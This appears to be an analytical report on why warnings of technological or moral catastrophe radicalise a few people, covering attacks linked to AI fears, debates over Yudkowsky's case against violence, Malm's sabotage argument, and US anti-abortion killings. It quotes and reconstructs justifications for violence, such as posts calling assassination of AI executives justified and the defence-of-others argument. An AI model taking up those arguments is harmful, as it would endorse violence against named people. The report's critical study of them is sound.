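# When warnings about catastrophic technology radicalize a fringe, and how movements have responded

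## The question and how to test it

Some political movements form around a warning that a technology or practice is killing on a vast scale, or soon will. Campaigners have said this about nuclear weapons, abortion, animal experiments, fossil fuels and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly everyone who accepts such a warning responds lawfully, by voting, marching or giving money, or does nothing. A few people have threatened, injured or killed those they held responsible. Scholars of terrorism and of social movements try to explain why these few turn to threats or violence. The movements need an answer too, because people who sincerely expect a disaster will keep warning about it.

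Fear of AI is common in the United States, but attacks linked to it are rare. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction because of AI likely. Nationally, that would be tens of millions of voters. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans worry that some technology will end the human race. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 167 million views, according to *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026). Investigators have linked only a handful of attacks to fear of AI, including the April 2026 attack on the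 home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Shallow belief may explain part of the gap. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll placed AI among their top two issues, and the pollsters suspect that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. But the gap also exists among the deeply committed. Schuurman (2020), in *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, writes that for every person who committed terrorist violence for al-Qaeda or the IRA, hundreds if not thousands of others with similarly extreme views did not.

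### Definitions

A single-issue movement wants to change one practice or policy and would leave the rest of the political order in place. Monaghan (2000), in *Single-Issue Terrorism*, notes that scholars classify the violent version as "sub-revolutionary" terrorism, in which attackers pressure a government without trying to overthrow it. She objects to treating such groups as weak offshoots of the left or the right, since their members come from many political backgrounds. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Single Issue Terrorism* places this violence at the "extreme fringes of broader movements". A fringe, in this sense, is the few people who share a movement's warning but reject its limits on tactics, whether or not they have ever attended a meeting.

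A catastrophe warning is a public claim that a technology or practice is causing, or will cause, death or ruin on a vast scale. It may be true or false, and the person who gives it may favour any tactics or none. Anti-technology extremism is the much narrower view that people must destroy the technological system and may use violence to do it. Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) describes its adherents as a fringe who have given up on regulating or reforming technology. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern, not extremism. It adds that some people who want to dismantle the whole technological system pursue that goal by legal, non-violent means.

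In this report, "violence" means force, or a credible threat of force, against people, and "property attack" means damage to things. Many authors merge the two. Monaghan's definition of violence, for example, covers illegal force against persons or property, so a smashed shop window and a letter bomb count toward the same total. Activists of the Animal Liberation Front, a British network she studied, held that only a sentient being can suffer violence, so they did not consider property damage violent.

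Combining property attacks with attacks on people, or leaving them out, settles part of the question in advance. A combined total makes a movement whose members wreck equipment but take care to hurt nobody look as dangerous as one whose members shoot people. If property attacks are left out, nobody can check whether they lead to attacks on people, an empirical question whose answer may differ between movements. Counting the two separately also lets us postpone the dispute over what to call terrorism. *Animal rights and environmental terrorism*, for instance, argues that most illegal acts for animals or the environment are not terrorism, partly because the activists lack the intentions the word implies. Some acts are hard to classify, such as a firebomb at an occupied house that burns only a door. It counts here as violence because it threatens whoever is inside.

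### Three explanations that could turn out false

Certainty framing presents the catastrophe as sure or nearly sure, often with a short deadline. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and come to feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply. If she is right, movements that predict near-certain catastrophe within a few years should produce more attackers than movements with similar grievances and vaguer forecasts. Attacks should become more common after a movement's forecasts become more certain. Attackers should be surer of the disaster than peaceful members of the same movement, and volunteers who read a confident forecast should approve of force more often than those who read a hedged one. A movement that preached a firm deadline for decades without violence would be strong evidence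 against her argument.

Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, as a sign of how widespread such thinking is. But a belief that common cannot by itself distinguish the few people who attack. In The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage puts much of the blame on technology executives who describe AI as inevitable and about to change everything, which can leave vulnerable people desperate. A fair test therefore has to cover promoters' promises as well as critics' warnings.

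A moral equivalence claim equates the opponent's conduct with murder, genocide or another crime that people may stop by force. Most people think it permissible to use force against a murderer in the act, so a listener who takes the word "murder" literally may feel entitled to use force too. This supposed mechanism has little to do with forecasts, since someone can call a practice murder without predicting anything. If moral equivalence claims drive violence, attacks should be concentrated in movements that make these claims, target the individuals accused, and come with talk of defending victims. Whole movements that use the same words and stay peaceful would be evidence against this explanation, as would a movement that uses the same words in two countries but has attackers in only one. An attacker's own statement is weak evidence either way, since a person who has already decided to attack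 will look for a justification afterwards.

Network structure is the pattern of ties in a movement, including friendships, chains of authority and the isolation of some members. The loosest pattern is leaderless resistance, in which individuals or small cells share a cause but take no orders. The network explanation holds that attackers believe much the same things as their peaceful comrades but differ in who is around them. It is hard to say which ties matter. Radical company might push people towards violence or hold them back, and a theory that allows both will fit any result.

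There is some evidence that extremist groups restrain violence. Leiden University's *Barriers to terrorism*, a study of 206 jihadist and right-wing extremists, found that belonging to an extremist group often made a person less likely to attack, largely because groups feared they could not survive a violent clash with the state. In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) observe that most groups do less violence than they could, and they use "internal brakes" to mean the ways members themselves limit it. They sort these brakes by whether they rest on strategic, moral or organisational reasoning, on members' wish to protect their self-image, or on how members define their enemies.

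Neither finding comes from a movement organised around a forecast of catastrophe, though British animal liberation is one of the three cases behind the typology of brakes. Still, they suggest a testable version of the network explanation. If it is right, attackers will lack ties to people with the standing to say no. They will have left the movement, been thrown out or never joined, or they will belong to a small circle that approves of violence. Violence will also rise when organisations break up. The explanation is wrong if attackers are as closely tied to moderate members as everybody else is.

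### Rival explanations

Several other explanations would make the rhetoric and the ties secondary. The most common one in writing on AI is that political channels are closed. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, finds a common pattern in past violence over technology: a concentrated harm, institutions that seem closed to complaint, and visible people to blame. The article offers a theoretical framework and does not test hypotheses. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* makes the same case for the United States in 2026, and criticizes law enforcement for beginning to monitor local opposition when officials should be taking its concerns seriously. Survey evidence is consistent with this, at least for attitudes. *Fueling the fire* (2026) surveyed 1,713 US adults around the 2024 presidential election. According to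 Dolan (2026), in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, intense anger tended to raise support for undemocratic practices only among people who thought politicians did not listen. If closed channels are the cause, attacks should follow lost court cases, bans and ignored petitions, and should fade when officials open a hearing, even if the movement's message stays the same.

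Police violence against protesters is a separate possible cause, although it often occurs alongside closed channels. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*, describe a long tradition of research on how clashes between states and protest movements escalate. If police violence is a cause, attacks should follow beatings and mass arrests, and the attackers should be people who were there or had friends there.

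An efficacy belief is a person's view of whether a given kind of action will work. Even in an open democracy, someone may conclude that peaceful campaigning is useless. Monaghan reports that violent animal rights activists gave the failure of traditional campaigning as a main reason for their choice. In the surveys behind the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, people who said they "gave up on politics" were more likely to have grown more favourable to political violence. Yet Schuurman's list of factors that seem to protect against terrorism includes apathy, the sense that nothing can change, and doubt that terrorism works. Despair about peaceful action should therefore lead to violence only in someone who thinks violence would work better. Someone who thinks neither would work takes no action, so a test has to measure beliefs about both.

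If a personal crisis, such as a lost job or a breakdown, turns a believer into an attacker, the dates of attacks should line up more closely with events in the attackers' lives than with the movement's statements. Some attackers should also have moved between causes before settling on one.

The last rival explanation is divisible harm. It concerns the catastrophe itself, which, unlike the factors in the other explanations, no organiser or police force can change. Some harm comes in separate parts, so one act can seem to prevent some of it. A person who regards each laboratory animal as a victim can believe that a break-in saved twenty of them, but no one can prevent part of a nuclear war in this way. If divisibility matters, violence should be more common where the harm comes victim by victim and rare where it would come all at once, even if warnings about the single disaster are more frightening.

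### Two traps

Suppose a historian reads the manifestos of ten attackers and finds that all ten were certain of disaster. She can't tell whether certainty sets the attackers apart until she reads what peaceful members of their movements wrote, because they may have been just as certain. Studying only the cases in which the thing to be explained happened is called selection on the outcome. Schuurman argues that much research on terrorism has this flaw, and that it creates a "specificity problem", in which the supposed causes are present in a great many people who never attack anyone. The same difficulty arises in comparing whole movements, because those that turned violent are famous, while those that gave equally dire warnings and stayed peaceful have left much less for a student of violence to read. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing movements by what they warned of, before looking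 at what their members did.

Schuurman and Carthy did something close to this for individuals. Their data, which also underlie the Leiden project, cover 206 extremists, of whom 103 had taken part in planning, preparing or carrying out terrorist violence and 103 had not. They published the factors that did not distinguish the two groups, which is useful because journals in the field prefer positive results. They also found that some factors were associated with violence only before radicalisation began, or only after it. Because half the sample was chosen for involvement in violence, the study can show which traits differ between the groups but not how likely any extremist is to attack.

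That likelihood depends on the base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole population before anyone considers a warning sign. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 ordinary adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe about supposed warning signs and compared their answers with records of 125 lone attackers. The attackers more often had a recent crisis, a recent job loss or escalating anger. But on a list of less sensitive troubles, such as money problems, broken promises and a death in the family, the ordinary adults reported an average of 5.3, while the attackers' records showed 3.2. Some of that difference must come from the method, because people remember slights that case files don't record. Even so, such troubles cannot identify an attacker, and neither can approval of violence, which 12.8% of the ordinary adults expressed.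 The study found no single factor that predicted violent extremism.

*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains that when violence is uncommon among psychiatric patients, even a highly accurate test will flag mostly people who would never have hurt anyone. Attackers are far rarer than violent patients, which makes this problem worse. Predicting over a shorter period also produces more false alarms. In a modelled example of suicide after discharge from hospital, *Suicide risk assessment* gives about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, and 4,600 or more over a single day. Tools built specifically for violent extremism don't solve the problem. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* notes that most lack validation, and that overestimating risk brings needless surveillance and stigma. In a movement of lawful critics, nearly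 all of those harms would fall on people who had done nothing.

Rhetoric could still have a causal effect. A message that tripled the chance of violence among its listeners would be a cause of violence, and worth rewording, even if almost all of them remained peaceful and nobody could have predicted who would become violent.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories can show the order of events, such as whether a split, a beating or a new deadline came before an attack. One peaceful movement with a firm deadline is enough to refute the claim that certainty always leads to violence. However, case histories cannot show how common any pattern is.

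Offender data allow comparison across many people, but only if they include extremists who did not attack. Such data are hard to find because, as Schuurman points out, extremists who did nothing do not attract the detailed reporting that killers do.

Surveys measure how common a belief is and what correlates with it. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a recent study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. This does not establish that the fear causes the support, since something else, such as distrust of government, could cause both. People's support for political violence also changes over time. Between 2022 and 2023, it rose among 14.2% of the UC Davis respondents and fell among 19.9%.

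Experiments can settle cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people to read either the confident forecast or the cautious one. But they usually measure opinions minutes later, in volunteers who were never likely to hurt anybody. No ethical experiment can have an attack as its outcome, so evidence about the step from opinion to action has to come from the cases and the offender files, which are incomplete.

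## Does believing in a catastrophe commit a person to violence?

Critics of catastrophe warnings sometimes argue that anyone who really believed one would have to support violence. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The catastrophe is nearly certain if things go on as they are.
2. It is imminent.
3. Force would make it less likely, or less bad.
4. Lawful means have failed or cannot work in time.
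5. No moral rule forbids force in this case.

Someone who accepted all five claims would have trouble explaining why force was wrong. But a catastrophe warning asserts at most the first two, and many warnings give neither a high probability nor a date. The other three concern tactics, politics and morals, and a person can be convinced of the danger and still reject any of them.

The 2026 essay *The "Rational" Conclusion* argues that people who warn that AI could cause human extinction hold a belief that commits them to violence. Many others made the same charge on social media after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and shares the fear of extinction, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One post he reproduces calls assassinations "clearly justified" for anyone who thinks that AI leaders will probably bring about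 human extinction. Other posters argue that because people who predict extinction condemn violence, they must be cowards or must not believe what they say.

The warnings could still cause violence without justifying it. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blames "AI doomers" so convinced of disaster that they have turned to violence. It also calls their attempt to stop AI "surely futile", a judgment that people who believe the warnings can share.

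The charge also applies to more people than those who make it intend. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If taking that risk seriously committed people to violence, it would commit the heads of these companies too. Promoters of AI can make the same argument in reverse. Mowshowitz reports that some of them call anyone who delays AI a murderer, because AI could cure diseases, and have threatened violence for that reason.

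### What the probability of disaster leaves out

The gap between believing in a disaster and having a reason to attack someone is easier to see in a formula:

benefit of an act = (p₀ − p₁) × S

Here p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe without the act, p₁ is the probability with it, and S is the size of the loss.

Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction at 95% and considers an attack that would not change it. If S is the size of the loss, the attack's benefit is (0.95 − 0.95) × S, which is zero. If he becomes 99% sure, it is still zero. The expected loss, p₀ × S, does grow with his certainty, and the argument may feel compelling because such a terrible loss seems to justify something drastic. But the expected loss measures how bad his situation is, and an act has value only if it improves the situation. A woman who puts the chance at 10% and knows how to bring it down to 9% has more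 reason to act than he does. If his attack discredits the people trying to pass a law and so raises the chance to 96%, its benefit is negative.

The probability of a catastrophe limits the benefit of any act meant to prevent it, because no act can remove more risk than there is. But for someone sure that disaster will come whatever anybody does, acting has no such benefit, because the probability is the same with or without the act (p₁ = p₀).

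People often go from the size of a risk to drastic action without asking how the action would affect the risk. One reader did this while discussing government policy on the forum LessWrong, in a comment under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a 2023 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reader called it all "a question of probabilities". He wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk is about 1%, but that above 50% "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

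An expected-value calculation alone cannot rule out violence, because when the stakes are huge, even tiny changes in probability matter. With eight billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and increasing it by the same amount loses as many. Nobody can measure changes that small, so a person who relies only on the arithmetic can justify almost anything by adjusting a number that can't be checked. Rejecting violence on these grounds requires showing that it would do no good or that it would do harm.

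### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers extinction the most likely result of building superhuman AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after the attack on Sam Altman's home, he argues that everyone an attacker might target is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. If the person about to make the next discovery died, another researcher would make a different one a few months later. Yudkowsky also argues that a ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligent system built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world.

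He contrasts AI with causes where partial success prevents some of the harm. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, and an opponent of abortion whose state outlaws it may count a thousand fewer abortions a year. But if somebody shut down 5% of AI research, he writes, everyone would die slightly later, rather than 5% fewer people dying. Being certain of extinction, he argues, does not make violence any more effective at preventing it, just as a parent's certainty that a child has terminal cancer does not mean that killing puppies will cure it.

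Yudkowsky does support the lawful use of force by states. He proposes a treaty to gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of internationally supervised datacentres, and he says openly that states would have to enforce it. Lawful force, he says, comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so they can predict it and avoid it by obeying. The victim of a private attack can't avoid it that way. He wants Altman to fear the law as everyone else does, but not to have to fear anything more.

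The dispute over this distinction began with Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI systems, and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his policy might start. Other opponents accused him of calling for people to bomb or nuke datacentres.

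In notes he added over the next two days, he answered that he had proposed action by states, using conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk he accepted was retaliation by the country they struck. In an earlier interview, however, he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons. When a reader quoted it to him in 2026, he withdrew the example and apologised.

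One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* as an enforceable treaty. Another pointed out that it would allow attacks on countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky concedes in his notes that this would be extraordinary, though he cites Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. His critics have a point, because it is hard to call bombing a country that never agreed to a rule "lawful". But the proposal is still no argument for a private attack, which would leave every other datacentre running.

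### Where the reply depends on facts

Readers of the 2026 essay disputed its account of what works. One replied that closing Google's laboratory might give the world months to pass a law or make AI safer. Another guessed that an attacker hopes to frighten other executives, a plan that doesn't depend on any of them being irreplaceable. A third suggested that terrorism draws attention to a cause. Yudkowsky answers that factions that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and politicians and then fail. If true, this would meet all three objections. He says that statistics support this claim, and several readers asked which ones.

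So the reply does not apply to someone who judges the facts differently. A person might believe that one company is far ahead of the rest, or that intimidation works, and agree with everything else in the essay. One reader thought the puppies were a poor comparison because nobody thinks that puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker does think that an AI executive is helping to cause extinction. Potential attackers, who most need the argument, would therefore not think it describes them.

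If violence is wrong only because it cannot work, the argument also gives no reason to reject it in cases like coal and abortion, where one act can prevent part of the harm.

Three other replies are meant to be stronger. The simplest is that people have a right not to be killed, and no forecast cancels it. Mowshowitz takes this position when he writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He adds that his allies talk so much about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees about the morality. This reply does not depend on any disputed claim about the AI industry. But most people who believe in rights also accept the use of force to stop a killer, so they need to explain why this case is different.

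One argument against violence is that a would-be attacker should distrust his own reasoning. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes himself as "running on hostile hardware". He suggests that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. On this view, anyone who concludes that the greater good requires a killing has reason to doubt his reasoning. This applies even to someone who thinks he has found an irreplaceable executive, so the argument that executives are replaceable would not dissuade him. But if he can't trust his plan, it is unclear why he should trust his forecast of extinction. The best answer is that a mistaken killing can't be undone, while other people can check a mistaken warning and reject it.

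A third argument against violence appeals to the rule of law. If one private person may use force because they are convinced of a great evil, so may anyone else with a conviction of their own. This argument depends on the condition of the law itself, so it is weaker where courts and elections are less open. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay cited Parliament's war against Charles I, in which the rebels claimed to be defending established rules that the king had broken. Another, who lives in Russia, wrote that the laws there make everyone a criminal, so nobody can avoid the state's force by obeying.

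### The defence-of-others argument

Anti-abortion militants made an argument that Yudkowsky's reply does not address, because they saw each abortion as a separate killing that somebody could prevent. Its best-known advocate was Paul Hill, a former minister who killed a doctor and his escort outside a Florida clinic in 1994. Before that, Hill and 33 others had signed a statement defending the killer of another doctor. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, reproduces the text in *The Signers*. The signers declared that any force that may be used to protect a born child may also be used to protect an unborn one. Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994) reports that none of the pastors and organisers who signed belonged to the mainstream movement.

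This argument joins a claim of moral equivalence to an ordinary legal rule. Rice and Tuskey, two lawyers who themselves regarded abortion as the killing of innocent people, explain the rule in *The Legality and Morality of Using Deadly Force to Protect Unborn Children* (1995). A man who sees his neighbour pointing a shotgun at his son may tackle the neighbour, and may even kill him if nothing less will save the boy. He must reasonably believe that the neighbour is about to use unjustified deadly force. His own force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary, meaning that no less drastic means would work. There must also be a causal link between his action and the harm he prevents.

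Whether a harm is divisible matters in law because the necessity defense requires a causal link between the act and preventing the harm. American courts had generally refused to let people who trespassed at abortion clinics plead necessity, and the Alaska Supreme Court compared the trespassers to anti-nuclear protesters. Somebody who trespasses at a factory that makes bomb casings can hardly expect to prevent a nuclear war. Rice and Tuskey thought the comparison was wrong, because people who block a clinic's door are trying to stop the abortions scheduled there that day, and may succeed.

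Even so, they rejected the killings. The law does not let anyone kill to prevent harm that is weeks or months away, so shooting a doctor on a golf course could never be justified on that ground. Outside a clinic, there would almost always be a way to prevent the harm without killing. They also expected courts to reject the defence while *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a constitutional right, and they held that Catholic teaching forbids intentional killing by private citizens. The judge barred Hill from presenting the defence to the jury, which convicted him in twenty minutes, according to the introduction to his legal brief (Hill, in *In Defense of Another*).

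Attacking an AI executive at their home clearly fails the same test. The harm lies in the future and depends on the work of thousands of other people, and the executive is not attacking anyone at that moment.

Other abortion opponents had to answer Hill without giving up the belief that abortion kills a child. Alvare, Arkes and colleagues tried to do so in *Killing Abortionists*, a symposium in the religious journal *First Things*. Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, came closest to conceding Hill's argument. He thought that if the movement's premise is true, Hill's act and the doctor's "cannot stand on the same moral plane", and he objected instead on grounds of prudence and respect for even bad laws. His discomfort shows that a claim of moral equivalence can put pressure on peaceful people who mean it literally.

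Most of the others made stronger arguments. Cardinal John O'Connor held that a Christian may defend someone with force but may not intend to kill, and he asked where the shooting would end once a clinic's guards fired back. Frederica Mathewes-Green, a pro-life writer, argued that doctors are replaceable, because a woman who wants an abortion will offer her money to someone else and "there will always be a taker". Yudkowsky made the same argument about AI researchers more than thirty years later, but Mathewes-Green was applying it to a harm that he treats as divisible. Even when a harm is divisible, an attacker prevents part of it only if nobody else steps in to do it.

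Several contributors objected to the violence because political channels were still open. Bernard Nathanson, a doctor who had once performed abortions, said that lethal force might be right against a doctor at the very start of an abortion if nothing else could stop him. But he objected that Hill had made himself judge and hangman in a country whose courts and legislatures were still open to him. Nathanson excused John Brown, who raided a federal arsenal in 1859 to start a slave revolt, because Brown believed that every legitimate means of protest was closed. Richard Land, a Southern Baptist official, also stressed open channels but condemned Brown. Two peaceful men could agree on the principle and still disagree about when a political system is closed enough to justify force, and a militant can exploit that disagreement.

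Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek, two evangelical writers, partly closed this gap by asking who had authorised Hill. They wrote that Christian thinkers who allowed rebellion still required it to have the backing of lower officials or a broad community. Hill had neither, and his church had excommunicated him. Under this argument, unlike the argument from replaceability, the decision does not rest on the would-be attacker's own view of the facts.

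### Malm's case for sabotage

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm argues that the climate movement has been too peaceful and should start destroying the equipment that burns or carries fossil fuels. Climate change is a divisible catastrophe on almost any account, and Malm goes no further than attacks on property. The book's cover copy describes accepting property destruction and violence as "the only route for revolutionary change" in earlier struggles. A reviewer quoted by Penguin Random House says that Malm wants a radical flank, a militant wing alongside the popular movement.

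Malm also answers fatalists, who say it is too late to prevent major climate change. According to Brian Martin's review, *Is sabotage needed to save the Earth?*, Malm replies that however bad things get, preventing them from getting worse will lengthen some people's lives. This treats harm as divisible, which gives people a reason to keep going. The same reason supports a lawful campaign against a coal mine just as well as it supports sabotage, so Malm also needs to show that lawful campaigning has failed and that sabotage would do better.

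Believing that one can prevent part of a larger harm does not explain why someone would attack machines but spare people. Hill held that belief and attacked a person. The restraint must come from a moral rule or from a judgement about what the public will tolerate. Martin reports that Malm describes saboteurs who were so careful that deaths and injuries were extremely rare.

Malm's critics mostly doubt that sabotage would work. A reviewer in the Sydney Review of Books largely accepts his history of past movements but points out that their success does not mean the same tactics would succeed now. Reform and Revolution's *A Review of Andreas Malm’s Book How to Blow up a Pipeline*, written from the socialist left, calls sabotage an elitist strategy and says Malm lacks faith that working people can build a movement of their own. Another problem is that wrecking a pipeline cuts emissions only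 if its owner does not repair it and nobody else supplies the oil.

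## Anti-abortion violence in the United States

Many American opponents of abortion say that it is murder, and mean it literally. Since 1993, attacks on abortion clinics and their staff have killed eleven people. If calling a practice morally equivalent to murder leads to violence, the evidence should be clearest in this movement.

### From sit-ins to shootings

The first protesters to break the law at clinics did so peacefully. John Cavanaugh-O'Keefe helped found the Pro-Life Nonviolent Action Project in 1977, and police arrested him more than 20 times at sit-ins, according to WORLD's *Pro-life progression*. In the late 1980s Operation Rescue, which Randall Terry founded, turned the sit-in into a mass blockade, with crowds sitting at clinic doors until police carried them away. The National Abortion Federation's *2019 Violence and Disruption Statistics* list 24,380 arrests at blockades by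 the end of 1989 and another 9,447 in the 1990s. Police arrested many people more than once, so the number of blockaders was smaller.

The National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers, recorded 25 bombings and 64 arsons between 1977 and 1989, but no murders. Bombers struck one clinic in Pensacola, Florida, twice in 1984. The four young people behind the second bombing, on Christmas Day, called it a gift to Jesus.

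The first murder also happened in Pensacola, where Michael Griffin shot David Gunn, a doctor, outside another clinic on 10 March 1993. A jury convicted Griffin of first-degree murder in less than three hours, Christianity Today reported. Later that year Shelley Shannon shot and wounded George Tiller, a doctor in Wichita, Kansas. In July 1994 Paul Hill, whose defence-of-others argument fellow abortion opponents had to answer, killed John Britton and his escort, James Barrett, at the clinic that bombers had hit ten years earlier. That December John Salvi shot dead a receptionist at each of two clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts. The attack later led activists from both sides to hold private talks in Boston. A jury convicted Salvi, and he died in prison before a court could hear his appeal.

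In 1998, a bomb at a clinic in Birmingham, Alabama, killed an off-duty police officer, and James Kopp shot and killed Barnett Slepian, a doctor, at his home in New York State. The next death in such an attack came more than ten years later, in May 2009, when Scott Roeder murdered Tiller, who was serving as an usher at his church in Wichita. Roeder is serving a life sentence.

The last three deaths came on 27 November 2015 at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs. Jennifer Markovsky and Ke'Arre Stewart had gone there to support other people, and Garrett Swasey was a police officer. Prosecutors charged Robert Dear with murder. He called himself a "warrior for the babies" in court and said he was guilty, but he never entered a formal plea. Evaluators found him mentally unfit for trial, and he remained unfit after forced medication. He died in federal custody on 22 November 2025 without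 having stood trial, according to CPR News' *Colorado Springs Planned Parenthood accused shooter dies in custody* (2025).

The table gives the federation's counts by period, with totals from the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report*.

| Period | Murders | Attempted murders | Bombings | Arsons | Arrests at blockades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1989 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 64 | 24,380 |
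| 1990–1999 | 7 | 16 | 15 | 96 | 9,447 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 2010–2019 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| 2020–2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 65 |
| Total | 11 | 26 | 42 | 203 | 33,914 |

The National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report* lists four arsons and no murders or bombings for 2025. Death threats and other threats of harm rose from 38 in 2024 to 81 in 2025.

These figures come from one side of the dispute, though the federation leaves out any incident it can't confirm. It thinks the true numbers are higher, because some clinics are not members and tired staff stop reporting. The counts have always included Canada, and from 2013 they also cover providers in Colombia and, for some years, Mexico City, but all eleven murders happened in the United States. The murder count is the most reliable, since a killing is hard to miss. The count of threats is much less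 reliable. It jumped from 1 in 2014 to 94 in 2015, when the federation widened the category.

### The Army of God and the signed statement

Some of the attackers acted in the name of the Army of God, which dates from 1982. The US government lists it as an underground terrorist organisation. But its members say they rarely communicate with each other, which makes it a case of leaderless resistance. Someone can carry out an attack and claim the name without being recruited.

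An attacker could expect praise from people he might never have met. Michael Bray, a minister who spent nearly four years in prison in connection with ten bombings, wrote a book defending the killing of doctors. The Village Voice's *Cheerleaders for Violence*, published after Slepian's murder, reports that he also held an annual banquet to honour people who had committed crimes against abortion providers.

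The best-known defence of killing is a statement that Hill wrote in 1993, while Griffin was awaiting trial, and signed with 33 others. They declared that Griffin should go free if he had killed Gunn to protect unborn children. Some of the signers whom the SPLC lists later withdrew their names. In 1994, Christianity Today reported about two dozen signers and described them as pastors and leaders of local "rescue" groups, which blockaded clinics.

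The signers came from twenty states, but several clearly knew each other. Three were Brays from the same town in Maryland. Four lived in Portland, Oregon, where the militant group Advocates for Life Ministries was based. David Trosch was a Catholic priest in Alabama, and John Brockhoeft was in prison for arson. Donald Spitz, from Virginia, became the Army of God's spokesman.

Hill is the only one of the 34 signers known to have killed anyone. One in 34 is a very high rate for murder, but because Hill wrote the statement, his case is not an independent test of how signing it affected people. The other signers do show that someone can go well beyond calling abortion murder, publicly defend a particular killing, and still not kill.

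### How the movement split

Other abortion opponents were arguing with the militants before Hill killed anyone. After the 1993 shootings of Gunn and Tiller, an article in Christianity Today called "justifiable homicide" a dangerous phrase. Its author thought that most of the movement rejected the idea by instinct but also needed reasons to reject it, because instinct might fail in an emotional moment.

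Hill's church went further and excommunicated him when he refused its elders' orders to stop publishing his defence of killing and not to promote it on Phil Donahue's television talk show. In April 1994, anti-abortion leaders at a meeting in Chicago also tried to change his mind. Christianity Today describes those leaders as mainstream, but the Southern Poverty Law Center, in what seems to be an account of the same meeting, calls them militants. It says the meeting turned into a debate about violence and led to a new hard-line group, the American Coalition of Life Activists. Many of the group's leaders had signed Hill's statement, and many of its members had been prominent in Operation Rescue. The split gave people who approved of killing their own organisation, where fewer members were likely to argue with them.

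On the day Hill killed Britton and Barrett, fourteen anti-abortion organisations held a joint press conference in Washington to condemn him. Judie Brown, president of the American Life League, called him a creation of "the tabloid talk show". The American Center for Law and Justice, which had been representing him in a free-speech case, dropped him. Advocates for Life Ministries said its views on force had been philosophical and called Barrett's murder wrong, but declined to judge the killing of Britton.

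Operation Rescue condemned the killings but continued to compare abortion to murder. Its director, Flip Benham, said "We are appalled", but added that the shootings reflected "the same spirit of murder" as the work inside the clinic, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). He also said he would have stepped between Hill and the victims, because nobody has the right to act as judge, jury and executioner. At the time, no court had convicted a member of Operation Rescue of violence at a clinic. Benham's position is a difficulty for the moral equivalence explanation, because he used much the same language as Hill but drew the opposite conclusion.

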